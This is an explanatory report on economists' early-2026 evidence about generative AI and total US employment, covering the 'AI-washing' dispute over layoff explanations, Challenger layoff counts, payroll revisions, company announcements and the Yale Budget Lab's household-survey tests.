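# Economists' Early-2026 Evidence on Generative AI and Total US Employment

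## The February 2026 dispute and the terms it turns on

In February 2026 economists in the United States and Britain argued that generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text and code on request) had so far had little or no measurable effect on total US employment. They were responding to the many companies that had named AI as a reason for layoffs over the previous year. Amazon's chief executive had predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink its corporate workforce, and in late January the company announced another 16,000 job cuts. Some of the economists also accused companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs caused mainly by other factors, such as over-hiring, weak demand or tariffs.

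So the dispute involved two arguments, one about national statistics and one about whether executives were giving their real reasons. Evidence on one is usually poor evidence on the other, but much of the coverage did not keep them separate.

### How the argument ran

The term "AI-washing", modelled on "greenwashing", predates the dispute and first described companies that claimed to use AI when they didn't. *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* (2026), a January 13 press release from Forrester, a market research firm that advises companies on technology, applied the term to layoffs. It defined AI-washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". An executive can fit this definition without lying, by cutting staff to save money while sincerely expecting the software to arrive later. The same month, Oxford Economics, a forecasting consultancy, said more bluntly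 that it suspected some firms of presenting the consequences of past over-hiring as good news.

The accusation reached a general readership on February 1, when the New York Times published an article by Lora Kelley, which the Oman Observer also ran as *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026). Kelley noted that employers had cited AI in announcing more than 50,000 layoffs in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, told Kelley that companies were cutting jobs because they expected AI to take over the work, though it had not yet done so. Molly Kinder, a senior research fellow at the Brookings Institution, said companies might cite AI anyway because it is a "very investor-friendly message" and sounds much better than admitting that the business is ailing.

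A day later, Fortune published an article citing national data that supported the doubts. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, reported that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, had found no sign of economy-wide disruption in the jobs Americans hold or in how long the unemployed stay out of work. "It just doesn't seem like there's major macroeconomic effects here," said Martha Gimbel, the center's executive director and cofounder. Gimbel also suggested a possible motive, that a chief executive who misjudged tariffs, immigration and the rest of the economy would rather talk about a changing world than admit mismanagement.

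The Guardian took up the accusation on February 8. Fabian Stephany, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, was another academic skeptic. That month the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated *Firm Data on AI*, a large survey of executives in four countries by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over three years.

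On February 19, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that some people were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, treated this as confirmation that companies do this, but the remark is weak evidence. Altman said he did not know what share of layoffs fitted the description, added that there was also "some real displacement by AI", and expected the effect to become palpable within a few years. He also has conflicting interests, because OpenAI gains if customers believe its products can do a worker's job but suffers if the public blames it for unemployment.

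Altman was speaking as a vendor, while Gimbel, Stephany and the Oxford Economics team were speaking as researchers on the economy or on work. J. P. Gownder, a vice president and principal analyst at Forrester whom reporters often quoted alongside them, drew on conversations with clients. In Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, he described talking every week with clients whose chief executives had ordered them to replace staff with AI. Nine times out of ten, he said, the client had no mature application ready and had not started on one. His account is useful evidence of what happens inside companies, but the nine-in-ten figure probably overstates the problem, because companies that already have a working system have less reason to ask a consultant how to build one. Gownder does expect AI to reduce employment, and the same report forecasts that AI and other automation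 will eliminate 10.4 million US jobs by 2030.

At least one later analysis, by the Financial Times, bears on the investor motive. It covered companies that had made AI-related layoffs and was carried in August 2026 in The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026). Fewer than half of the job-cut announcements over the previous year lifted the share price the next day. This weakens the idea that citing AI reliably raises share prices, but it doesn't show whether executives expected it to, which is what the accusation depends on.

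Rogelberg's article on Altman also mentioned evidence that points the other way, a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, director of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found a 13% relative decline in employment for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The main items that people cited in the dispute were of very different kinds:

| Study or count | Kind of evidence | What it records |
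|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | Government survey of households | Occupations people hold; length of unemployment |
| Oxford Economics | Announced cuts by stated reason; productivity figures | Employers' explanations; output relative to work done |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Survey of executives | Executives' own estimates for their firms |
| Brynjolfsson's study | Payroll records | Employment by age and occupation |
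| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Count of company announcements | Planned layoffs, by the reason employers gave |
| Forrester | Forecast and client conversations | Expected job losses; companies' readiness to use AI |

### The job market at the time

The labor market was already unusual when economists looked for an effect of AI in early 2026. Employers were laying off few people and also hiring few, which economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" market. This was fairly comfortable for people with jobs but not for people looking for one. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, described the pattern as persisting into January, when employers laid off or discharged 1.0% of workers.

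The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), on February 11, in the middle of the dispute. It reported that unemployment was 4.3% in January, up from 4.0% a year earlier, and that employers added 130,000 jobs during the month. More importantly, the bureau cut its estimate of job growth for all of 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month in an economy with more than 158 million payroll jobs. Employers had added 1.46 million jobs in 2024. According to the National Association of Home Builders (2026), 2025 was the weakest year for job growth since 2003, excluding recession years.

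The correction came from benchmarking. Each month the bureau estimates payrolls from a sample of employers, and once a year it adjusts those estimates to match the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers file. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reports that this adjustment lowered the March 2025 level by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%. The average absolute revision over the previous ten years was 0.2%. People who commented on the job market in the first days of February were therefore looking at payroll totals that the bureau was about to revise down. The Yale finding did not depend on those totals, since it came from the separate survey of households.

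Payroll figures since then look more reliable. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimated that the March 2026 figure would be revised by only 79,000 jobs, about 0.1%. The final revision is due in February 2027.

In 2025, health care added an average of 33,000 jobs a month, more than twice the small net gain for the whole economy, so employment in the rest of the economy fell. The federal government accounts for some of that decline. By January 2026, federal employment had fallen by 327,000, or 10.9%, from its October 2024 peak, partly because workers had accepted a deferred resignation offer.

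Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, attributed much of the slowdown in job growth to the supply of workers. In MNI's *Rough Transcript of Chair Powell’s January Press Conference* (2026), he points to lower immigration and lower labor force participation, and says that demand for labor fell by a similar amount, perhaps slightly more, which is why unemployment crept up. According to AEI's *The AI Jobs ‘Bloodbath’ That Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026), Moody's Analytics similarly attributed the fall in monthly job growth from about 175,000 to near zero both to immigration restrictions and to government budget cuts, tariffs and business uncertainty.

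Gimbel added two slower-moving causes, the aftermath of the pandemic hiring surge and the Federal Reserve's earlier interest rate increases. The Fed had since been lowering rates, and on January 28 it held its policy rate at 3.5% to 3.75% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The pandemic correction was sharpest in technology, the sector whose AI announcements drew the most attention. Kelley cited a tracker that counted more than 700,000 tech layoffs worldwide since 2022 and attributed many of them to companies reversing their over-hiring.

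Official accounts mention AI, but as a minor factor. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for the January meeting record several policymakers' reports that businesses were cautious about hiring because they were unsure about the economic outlook and about how AI and other automation would affect the labor market. This caution is a modest effect of AI on hiring, and it can occur even if AI has not taken over any work. Powell had gone a little further in October 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that he linked the slowdown at least partly to what chief executives were telling investors about doing more with fewer people.

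The other causes are large enough to explain a weak job market without AI. But nobody in these accounts estimated how much each cause contributed to the slowdown, so AI could account for some of the "softer demand for labor."

### Total employment, gross losses and exposure

Total employment is the number of people with jobs in the whole economy. It changes by the difference between hires and departures, which is small relative to either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports that in December 2025 employers hired about 5.29 million people and about 5.25 million left their jobs, a net gain of roughly 40,000. Of those who left, 3.2 million quit and 1.8 million lost their jobs through layoffs and discharges, a category that includes firings for cause and the end of seasonal work.

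A company can therefore lay off thousands of people, for AI or any other reason, without changing total employment if other employers hire as many. Employment can also fall without layoffs, though this gets less attention. A company that stops replacing people who quit reduces employment without issuing a press release, and layoff counts don't include those lost jobs.

In the bureau's survey of employers, a monthly change must reach about 122,000 jobs to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The threshold for the household survey is about 650,000, which makes it less suited to detecting monthly changes in total employment. But the household survey is broader, covering farm workers and many of the self-employed, and it is the source of estimates for demographic groups.

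To look beyond total employment, researchers usually sort occupations by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Actual use of AI is measured separately. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, many occupations rank differently on exposure and use, and the various scores do not fully agree with each other. High exposure does not imply that employment will fall, because a tool that speeds up part of a job can raise demand for the people who do it. Commentators had expected AI to hit software developers and paralegals early, but in figures that The Economist compiled and AEI reprinted, the number of US developers rose 7% and the number of paralegals rose 21% over roughly three years from late 2022. The number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell by about 20% over the same period.

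### Three claims that the debate merged

There are three separate claims here: that AI has eliminated no jobs, that it has not visibly changed total employment, and that companies misstate their reasons for cutting jobs.

Hardly anyone in February argued that AI had eliminated no jobs at all. Gimbel spoke of major macroeconomic effects, a much higher bar, and Altman acknowledged some displacement. Goldman Sachs, whose forecast AEI also quotes, expected AI to reduce employment in the industries most open to automation by at least 20,000 a month during 2026, partly offset by new AI-related jobs elsewhere. A loss of 20,000 jobs would be about a sixth of the monthly change the employer survey can detect. Over a year, losses at that rate would total 240,000 before any offset, more than 2025's total job growth of 181,000.

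Employment growth had nearly stopped, but the economists held that no effect of AI was visible in the total. The Yale evidence supports this somewhat indirectly, through the mix of occupations and the length of unemployment, on the reasoning that a technology displacing workers on a large scale should disturb at least one of them. Brynjolfsson drew nearly the opposite lesson from the revised payroll numbers, though a flat total is consistent with either view. He reasoned that if output was growing at a healthy rate while employers added only 181,000 jobs in a year, workers were producing more, and he gave AI some of the credit.

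National statistics cannot show whether companies misstate their reasons for cutting jobs, because they do not measure motives. Part of the difficulty is that "because of AI" can mean that software now does the work, that managers expect it to, or that the company wants to spend the salary money on AI. Amazon said that most of its cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy, but according to Kelley, most analysts believed that it was freeing up money for data centers and similar expenses. A company that cut jobs for that reason could truthfully cite AI even if AI had replaced none of its workers.

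Fortune's February 2 headline went straight from stable national data to "questions of 'AI-washing'", but the national data can't show whether employers' explanations for layoffs were true. The figures would have looked much the same even if AI had caused all of the roughly 50,000 layoffs that employers blamed on it in 2025. And even if all those explanations were false, AI could still have reduced employment at companies that announced nothing and hired fewer people.

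## What companies said about AI and layoffs, and how the announcements are counted

Almost every layoff figure in the February dispute came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a private outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month the firm publishes a count of the job cuts that US-based employers have announced, and in 2023 it added AI to its list of reasons for the cuts. Its AI figure is the number of jobs that employers said they would cut while giving AI as the reason. Reporters had little else to cite, and they often treated this figure as the number of people who had lost their jobs to software.

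### What Challenger counts

CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that publishes guides to economic releases, says the Challenger count is based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. Large employers generally have to notify the state before a mass layoff. Judging by the cases it discusses, Challenger also follows company statements, union press releases and news coverage. The count leaves out companies that cut jobs in small batches over a long period.

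An announced job cut is not always a layoff. In an earlier note on the series, CME Group (2025) explained that employers' announcements can include closing vacant positions and canceling plans to hire, and that the cuts may happen immediately, later or never. Some of the jobs belong to people who will take early retirement. This helps explain why, as Carrier Management (2025) reported, actual layoffs stayed low at least through mid-September 2025, even though planned cuts rose 65% over the first ten months of the year.

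Challenger also records job cuts in the month a company announces them, whether they are planned for the next week or the next four years. Blumenfeld (2026) noted in the November 2026 *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. Challenger evidently counted the whole plan in November. This practice is defensible because Challenger can observe only the announcement, and companies rarely report each later step. But it means that a high monthly count may include jobs that people will still hold years later.

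Challenger, Gray & Christmas classifies job cuts by the reason the employer gives, as two cases in its *Challenger Report* (2026) for July show. Visa announced a 7% reduction and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, so Challenger filed those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions in utilization review, the checking of whether treatment is necessary and covered, after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI. Hospital leaders called that misleading and did not make clear what the product was, so Challenger filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

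Visa's cuts are in the AI total and Montefiore's are not, even though Montefiore already had software in place and Visa was describing a future change. The rule is sensible because the firm doing the counting cannot check what software employers use. But it makes the AI category depend on what employers are willing to say, and cuts can be included based on what an employer expects AI to do.

Challenger also appears to give each cut a single reason. Its 28 categories for 2025 add up exactly to the year's total of 1,206,374, which would not happen if it had counted some jobs under two reasons. Most large layoffs have several causes. If a company over-hired in 2021, lost sales in 2025 and bought AI software in between, Challenger will count its layoffs in one category, depending largely on how the company words its announcement.

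Counts based on employers' stated reasons can miss many job cuts caused by tariffs. Employers cited tariffs for only 7,908 cuts in 2025, about one-seventh of the number they attributed to AI. But they attributed 253,206 to "market and economic conditions," and BenefitsPRO (2025) pointed out that executives who speak of market headwinds are often responding to weak demand, tariff worries or investors who want higher margins. The gap between the AI and tariff figures is therefore poor evidence that AI eliminated more jobs than tariffs did.

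### The figures available in February

According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), published on January 8, employers cited AI for 54,836 planned cuts in 2025, or 4.5% of the total. The largest category was downsizing led by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), with 293,753 cuts among federal workers and contractors. Even without those cuts, AI's share was only 6%. Adding all 20,219 cuts in the separate "possibly AI" category would raise the AI figure to about 75,000.

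The job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 were also spread very unevenly across the year. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) listed AI as the second-most cited reason for cuts that month, behind cost-cutting. Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years* put the number of AI-attributed cuts in October at 31,039. That was 57% of the year's total, while December had 142.

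The next report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026), came out on February 5, in the middle of the dispute. It counted 108,435 cuts announced in January, of which employers attributed 7,624, or 7%, to AI. Since 2023, employers had attributed 79,449 cuts to AI, about 3% of all those announced. Contract losses accounted for the most cuts in January, mainly because UPS was cutting 30,000 jobs as it wound down its work for Amazon.

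Dow's cuts probably made up more than half of January's AI figure. Chemical companies announced 4,701 cuts that month, most of them in one Dow announcement that cited a shift to AI and automation. Amazon's 16,000 cuts cannot be in the AI figure, because they are more than twice that figure. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the firm that counts the announcements, said Amazon's cuts seemed "due more to over hiring and reducing layers than to the new technology."

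Amazon was the most prominent example in the February coverage. Challenger had in effect already declined to count Amazon's latest layoffs as AI layoffs, so anyone trying to show that the AI count was inflated needed other examples.

### How the count grew during 2026

AI became the most-cited reason for job cuts in March and remained so through July. Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025), a page with a running news feed, recorded 15,341 AI-attributed cuts for March, and CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* reported 21,490 for April. According to eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026), AI-attributed cuts for the year reached 87,714 by the end of May, already more than in all of 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for June recorded another 14,029.

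| 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

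The AI figures for February and for August to October are differences between cumulative totals.

AI-attributed job cuts fell sharply after July, with fewer in the three months to October combined than in July alone. *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026) reports that market and economic conditions were the leading reason for cuts in September. The count makes more sense as a record of when a fairly small number of large employers made announcements than as a measure of AI adoption, because companies did not stop using AI in August.

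AI-attributed cuts rose again in November. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief, reported 20,992 for the month, more than 16 times October's number, and 142,393 for the year. CEO Magazyn Polska's *Zwolnienia związane z AI. W USA zapowiedziano 75 tys. cięć* (2026) gave the same annual figure. That figure fits Challenger's earlier reports, since adding the 71,825 cuts counted through 2025 gives CFi.CN's cumulative total of 214,218. Market and economic conditions remained the leading reason for job cuts, at one-third of November's total. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a reprint from The Hill, put AI's share at 28%.

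Andy Challenger said November was different because consumer products makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI for job cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. CFi.CN named Procter & Gamble and Allstate, which was planning staff reductions alongside AI efficiency projects. In July, Challenger had described AI-related cuts outside technology as limited, and his firm had found only one layoff attributed to AI in health care, affecting 39 jobs at a California telehealth provider.

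The spread to other industries may matter a lot, but Procter & Gamble's plan, which has four years to run, probably accounts for much of the November figure. The plan also concerns making and shipping goods, where "automation" can mean robots and conveyor systems as easily as generative AI.

AI's share of all announced job cuts rose from under 5% in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21% a year later, but this overstates the growth in cuts attributed to AI. The number of those cuts grew by 160%, and their share rose faster because total announced cuts fell 41% once the federal downsizing had passed. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 12%.

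Other counts differ because they use different rules. Duarte's *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025), a running list last updated in October 2026, put the number of employees affected in 2026 at more than 170,000, when Challenger's figure was around 120,000. Duarte included layoffs in which companies or major news reports directly named AI or automation as a driver, while Challenger counts each layoff under a single main reason. The higher number deserves less weight because Duarte's standard is looser and the source is a commercial site about degree programs.

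### What the companies said, and what they said later

Forrester argued in January that many companies blaming AI for layoffs had no mature application ready, which suggests testing a company's explanation by asking whether its AI was ready when the layoffs happened. Gownder told the Guardian in February that a company without such an application could need 18 to 24 months to replace a person with AI, if the replacement worked at all. If that is right, a company that starts its AI project on the day of the layoffs must leave the work undone, give it to the remaining staff or send it elsewhere for a year or more.

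The argument is weaker against companies that had already built their systems, and it hardly applies to tools that a programmer can install in an afternoon. It also depends on the assumption that AI must take over a whole job. A team of ten whose members each save a tenth of their time may manage with nine people, even if the software could not do any one member's job.

A second test is whether the company identifies the work that AI changes. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that Challenger and Lightcast, a labor market data company, were both telling employers that a layoff plan needs to do this. Few of the best-known announcements identified that work.

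Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in a memo on October 28, 2025. She called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said the company needed to be leaner, with fewer layers. News coverage widely presented the cuts as an AI layoff, though Galetti had not said that software was doing anyone's job. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least." He attributed them to culture, meaning the layers of management that had built up as Amazon grew. If Challenger had counted the 14,000 cuts under AI, they would make up a quarter of its AI total for 2025.

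Jassy's remark deserves more weight than the memo because he was answering a direct question about the cause and passed up an explanation that many investors would have liked. Deployed AI is unlikely to have taken over much of the work of the employees Amazon laid off in October, and nothing about the January round suggests otherwise.

In a regulatory filing on January 27, 2026, Pinterest said it would cut just under 15% of its staff and move resources to AI-focused roles and products. It did not say that AI had taken over the eliminated jobs. Two weeks later, when the company reported disappointing results, its chief executive, Bill Ready, pointed to large retailers that had reduced their advertising because of tariffs. Both explanations may be sincere, but a shortage of revenue is at least as good a reason for cutting staff as a shift in strategy toward AI.

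Two days after Pinterest's announcement, Dow announced about 4,500 job cuts and stressed AI and automation. The chemical industry was in a long slump, and Dow had announced 1,500 job cuts a year earlier as part of an ordinary cost-saving program. Chemical plants have used automation for decades, and newer software could well take over some of Dow's back-office work. But Challenger's summary describes a shift to *implementing* the technology, so most of the replacement still lay ahead.

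HP said in November 2025 that it would cut between 4,000 and 6,000 jobs by the end of its 2028 fiscal year, using AI to speed up product development, customer support and internal operations. This is more specific than most announcements, and current software can do some customer support work. However, HP had announced a cut of the same size in November 2022, about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because demand for personal computers was falling. HP would therefore probably have looked for savings even without AI. AI may have influenced which jobs HP chose to cut and how it explained the choice. With three years left in the plan, there were few cases of AI already replacing HP workers to examine.

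The case that AI really replaced workers is much stronger at Salesforce. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company, said in a podcast interview released around the start of September 2025 that he had reduced customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling so many conversations. The agents were already running, and the company could count the cases they closed. Salesforce then explained that it had stopped refilling support positions as the number of cases fell and had moved hundreds of the employees into sales and other work. AI therefore plausibly took over a substantial part of the support work, but fewer than 4,000 people were laid off.

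Salesforce sells the same agents to other companies, so Benioff's staffing figures were also an advertisement and should be treated with caution.

**Duolingo.** Luis von Ahn, head of the language-learning company, told staff in April 2025 that Duolingo would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Many users were angry. In May he wrote that he did not see AI replacing what Duolingo's employees do, and that the company was hiring at the same speed as before. Commentators took this as a retreat, but it was compatible with his earlier statement, which concerned contractors. Language models are good at translating sentences and drafting exercises, and Duolingo used generative AI to help launch 148 new courses that spring. Duolingo is probably the clearest example among these companies of AI taking over paid work, but it barely registers in layoff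 statistics because companies don't announce a layoff when they give contractors less work.

On February 26, 2026, after most of the arguments in the dispute had been published, the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, told shareholders that the business was strong and that AI tools had changed what it takes to build and run a company. Of all these executives, Dorsey claimed most plainly that AI had made such a large share of a company's staff unnecessary. Block's cuts probably account for most of Challenger's AI figure for February.

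Block had working AI tools, including an agent called Goose that its engineers had built and used for more than a year. But its workforce had roughly tripled during the pandemic, and Dorsey acknowledged after the announcement that the company had over-hired, partly by building separate structures for its two main products, Square and Cash App. When Block cut about 900 people in March 2025, he told staff that the cuts were not meant to replace them with AI. Goose and similar tools could have taken over a good part of the programming work within that year, but it is much harder to believe that they took over the work of two in five employees across the company, including those in sales, compliance and management.

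### Why a company might cite AI, or avoid it

The usual explanation for why companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs is that investors like to hear about AI. Andy Challenger said in the release of the January figures that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it." Block's shares rose more than 20% in after-hours trading on the day of its announcement. CBS News mentioned the sneaker maker Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI, but Allbirds was changing its business, not explaining a layoff.

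These are conspicuous cases, and the Financial Times analysis found no reliable next-day gain in share prices. Next-day prices are a crude measure because they also reflect earnings, which companies often release at the same time. A layoff can also signal trouble, whatever reason the company gives. Still, an executive who saw Block's shares jump might cite AI in the hope of a similar gain.

Apart from any concern about its share price, a company that over-hired may blame AI for layoffs because it is reluctant to admit mismanagement, as Gimbel suspected. The people who approved the hiring in 2021 are often still in charge. Challenger's report on 2025 named both over-hiring and the rapid shift to AI as causes of job losses in technology. The two causes are hard to separate in any one company, which helps executives who would rather talk about AI.

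Blaming tariffs for layoffs also carries a political risk. In April 2025, after a report that Amazon would show customers how much tariffs added to prices, the White House press secretary called the idea "a hostile and political act," and Amazon said it had never approved the plan for its main store. Other companies could conclude that they risk an attack from the president if they publicly blame tariffs, but not if they blame AI. Fear of such an attack is a plausible motive and would help explain why employers cited tariffs for so few cuts, but direct evidence is lacking because companies don't usually disclose that they stayed silent out of fear.

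Companies also have reasons not to mention AI when they announce layoffs. Employees who hear that software replaced their colleagues may stop cooperating with the next AI project or start looking for another job. The reaction to von Ahn's memo showed that customers can object too. Montefiore's contract would have required the hospital to meet with union leaders if it admitted that AI had replaced the nurses.

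The balance between these motives seems to have shifted during 2026. "Naming AI in a layoff announcement can win over investors," Andy Challenger said in the July report, but it can also drive away current and prospective employees. He added that companies had gone from hedging to citing AI aggressively. If so, part of the growth in the count came from employers giving a reason in 2026 that they would have withheld in 2025. Nobody has measured how large that part is. Challenger expected the pressure to reverse as regulation takes shape, with companies choosing their words more carefully and AI's effect on jobs becoming harder to track.

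## Household survey data on jobs, occupations and unemployment

The Challenger count depends on what employers choose to disclose. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly government survey behind the unemployment rate, avoids this problem because households report on their own work. The Yale Budget Lab study, the most cited in the February dispute, used the CPS, as did several later studies.

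### What the survey asks and how precise it is

Census Bureau interviewers conduct the survey for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). They ask what each person in the household did during one week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. Under the definitions in the BLS handbook chapter *Current Population Survey*, anyone who did at least one hour of paid work that week counts as employed. People without work count as unemployed if they were available for a job and had actively looked for one in the past four weeks, or were waiting to be recalled from a temporary layoff. Everyone else is outside the labor force. A laid-off copywriter who stops looking for work and goes back to school therefore no longer counts toward the unemployment rate.

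The interviewers record an occupation for each worker and classify unemployed people by the last job they held. This complicates research on AI because people who have never worked have no occupation in the data, so a graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer is not counted as an unemployed programmer. The survey sorts unemployed people by whether they lost a job, quit, returned to the labor force or are new to it, but it has no category for losing a job to technology. Researchers have to infer any effect of AI by comparing groups of workers.

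The sample contains about 60,000 eligible households. According to BLS's *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey*, each household takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four more. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that the response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020, and that households seem to have become even less willing to respond after the 2025 government shutdown. The shutdown also left the survey with no data for October 2025. BLS notes that the sample is no larger than it was in 1981, although the population has grown by 61%. One respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago.

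In the household survey, an occupation with 350,000 workers has about 100 respondents in a given month. If five of them leave, the estimate falls by 17,500 people. This is why Equitable Growth, a research organization, warns that a single occupation such as computer programming is hard to follow in the monthly figures.

BLS usually gives its margins of error at 90% confidence. The margin is 1.645 times the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from one sample to another. In an example from BLS's *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*, unemployment among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree is 2.8%, with a standard error of 0.13 points, so the interval runs from about 2.6% to 3.0%. The survey is currently designed so that a month-to-month change of 0.3 percentage points in the national unemployment rate should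 be statistically significant. The earlier standard, described in an older BLS guide, was roughly 0.2 points.

Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over many months and grouping occupations together, but averaging does not help when the survey itself changes. In January 2026 the bureau adopted new population estimates, which lowered measured employment by 1.4 million without anyone losing a job, according to BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. Such breaks distort counts of workers more than the shares and rates that most of the AI studies use.

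### The Yale Budget Lab's tests

Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues published the first version of the Yale study on October 1, 2025. It covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, they explain that if generative AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs it most threatens. They looked for signs of this in several ways, starting with the occupational mix, which is the share of all workers in each occupation.

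To measure how far the mix had moved, they used a dissimilarity index:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| s_{i,1} - s_{i,0} \right|$$

Here $s_{i,0}$ and $s_{i,1}$ are occupation $i$'s shares of employment at the start and end. Suppose three occupations employ 50%, 30% and 20% of workers, and these shares change to 47%, 31% and 22%. The absolute changes are 3, 1 and 2 points, which add up to 6. Half of that is 3 points, so 3% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. The formula halves the sum because it counts each shift twice, as a loss for one occupation and a gain for another.

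The index measures change in the mix of occupations, not how many people switched occupation. If a teacher and a nurse trade professions, the index does not change. It can also rise without anyone switching, as older workers retire from one occupation and graduates enter another. Some press coverage, including *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* (Urwin, 2025), treated the index as the percentage of workers who had switched. Urwin's percentages also show the slowest change in the period since ChatGPT, the opposite of what the co-authors report, so they are best ignored.

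The Yale team compared the period since ChatGPT's release with the early years of commercial computers and the commercial internet, whose starting points a separate Brookings review gives as 1984 and 1996. The occupational mix had changed slightly faster since November 2022 than in either earlier period, but the faster change began before ChatGPT came out. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix changed more in information, finance, and professional and business services than in the economy as a whole, and that those trends also predated ChatGPT.

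The timing is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the speed-up. But AI could still have contributed to later changes, because the pandemic's effects on the occupational mix could have faded as AI's effects grew, leaving the index on much the same path. The index also measures only changes in occupations' shares of employment, so it would not move if every occupation lost 5% of its workers, even though millions of people would be out of work.

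Sampling error also tends to raise the index slightly even when nothing has changed, because the formula takes absolute values and so chance errors in the occupations' shares do not cancel out. Each respondent now represents more people than before, so sampling error may explain some of the slightly faster change since 2022. If so, the Yale conclusion would be a bit stronger than it looks.

The second test used exposure scores from research by OpenAI, which rate occupations by the share of tasks that ChatGPT could help a worker finish in half the time. The team sorted workers into low-, medium- and high-exposure jobs and found that the share in each group had been stable since early 2023. This test is more informative about AI than the dissimilarity index because it shows the direction of change. If AI were displacing people on a large scale, the high-exposure share should fall. But a stable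 share can hide losses in some exposed occupations and gains in others. For instance, growth in the number of paralegals and software developers would partly offset the fall in the number of secretaries since late 2022.

The third test concerned the unemployed. If AI were pushing people out of exposed jobs and making it hard for them to find new ones, the long-term unemployed should increasingly come from those jobs. On average, AI could speed up 25% to 35% of the tasks in unemployed people's previous occupations, and this share was no higher for those who had been unemployed longer.

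This test would be slow to detect a new wave of layoffs. The CPS records how long people have been looking for work so far, not how long they eventually take to find it. A sudden rise in layoffs would add short spells and so at first lower the average duration of unemployment among the people affected.

The researchers also compared the occupations of college graduates aged 20 to 24 with those of graduates aged 25 to 34. The difference had grown slightly, which could fit the payroll evidence that AI is reducing jobs for young workers. It could equally reflect a cooling job market, which usually affects new entrants most, and the researchers warned that the samples were small.

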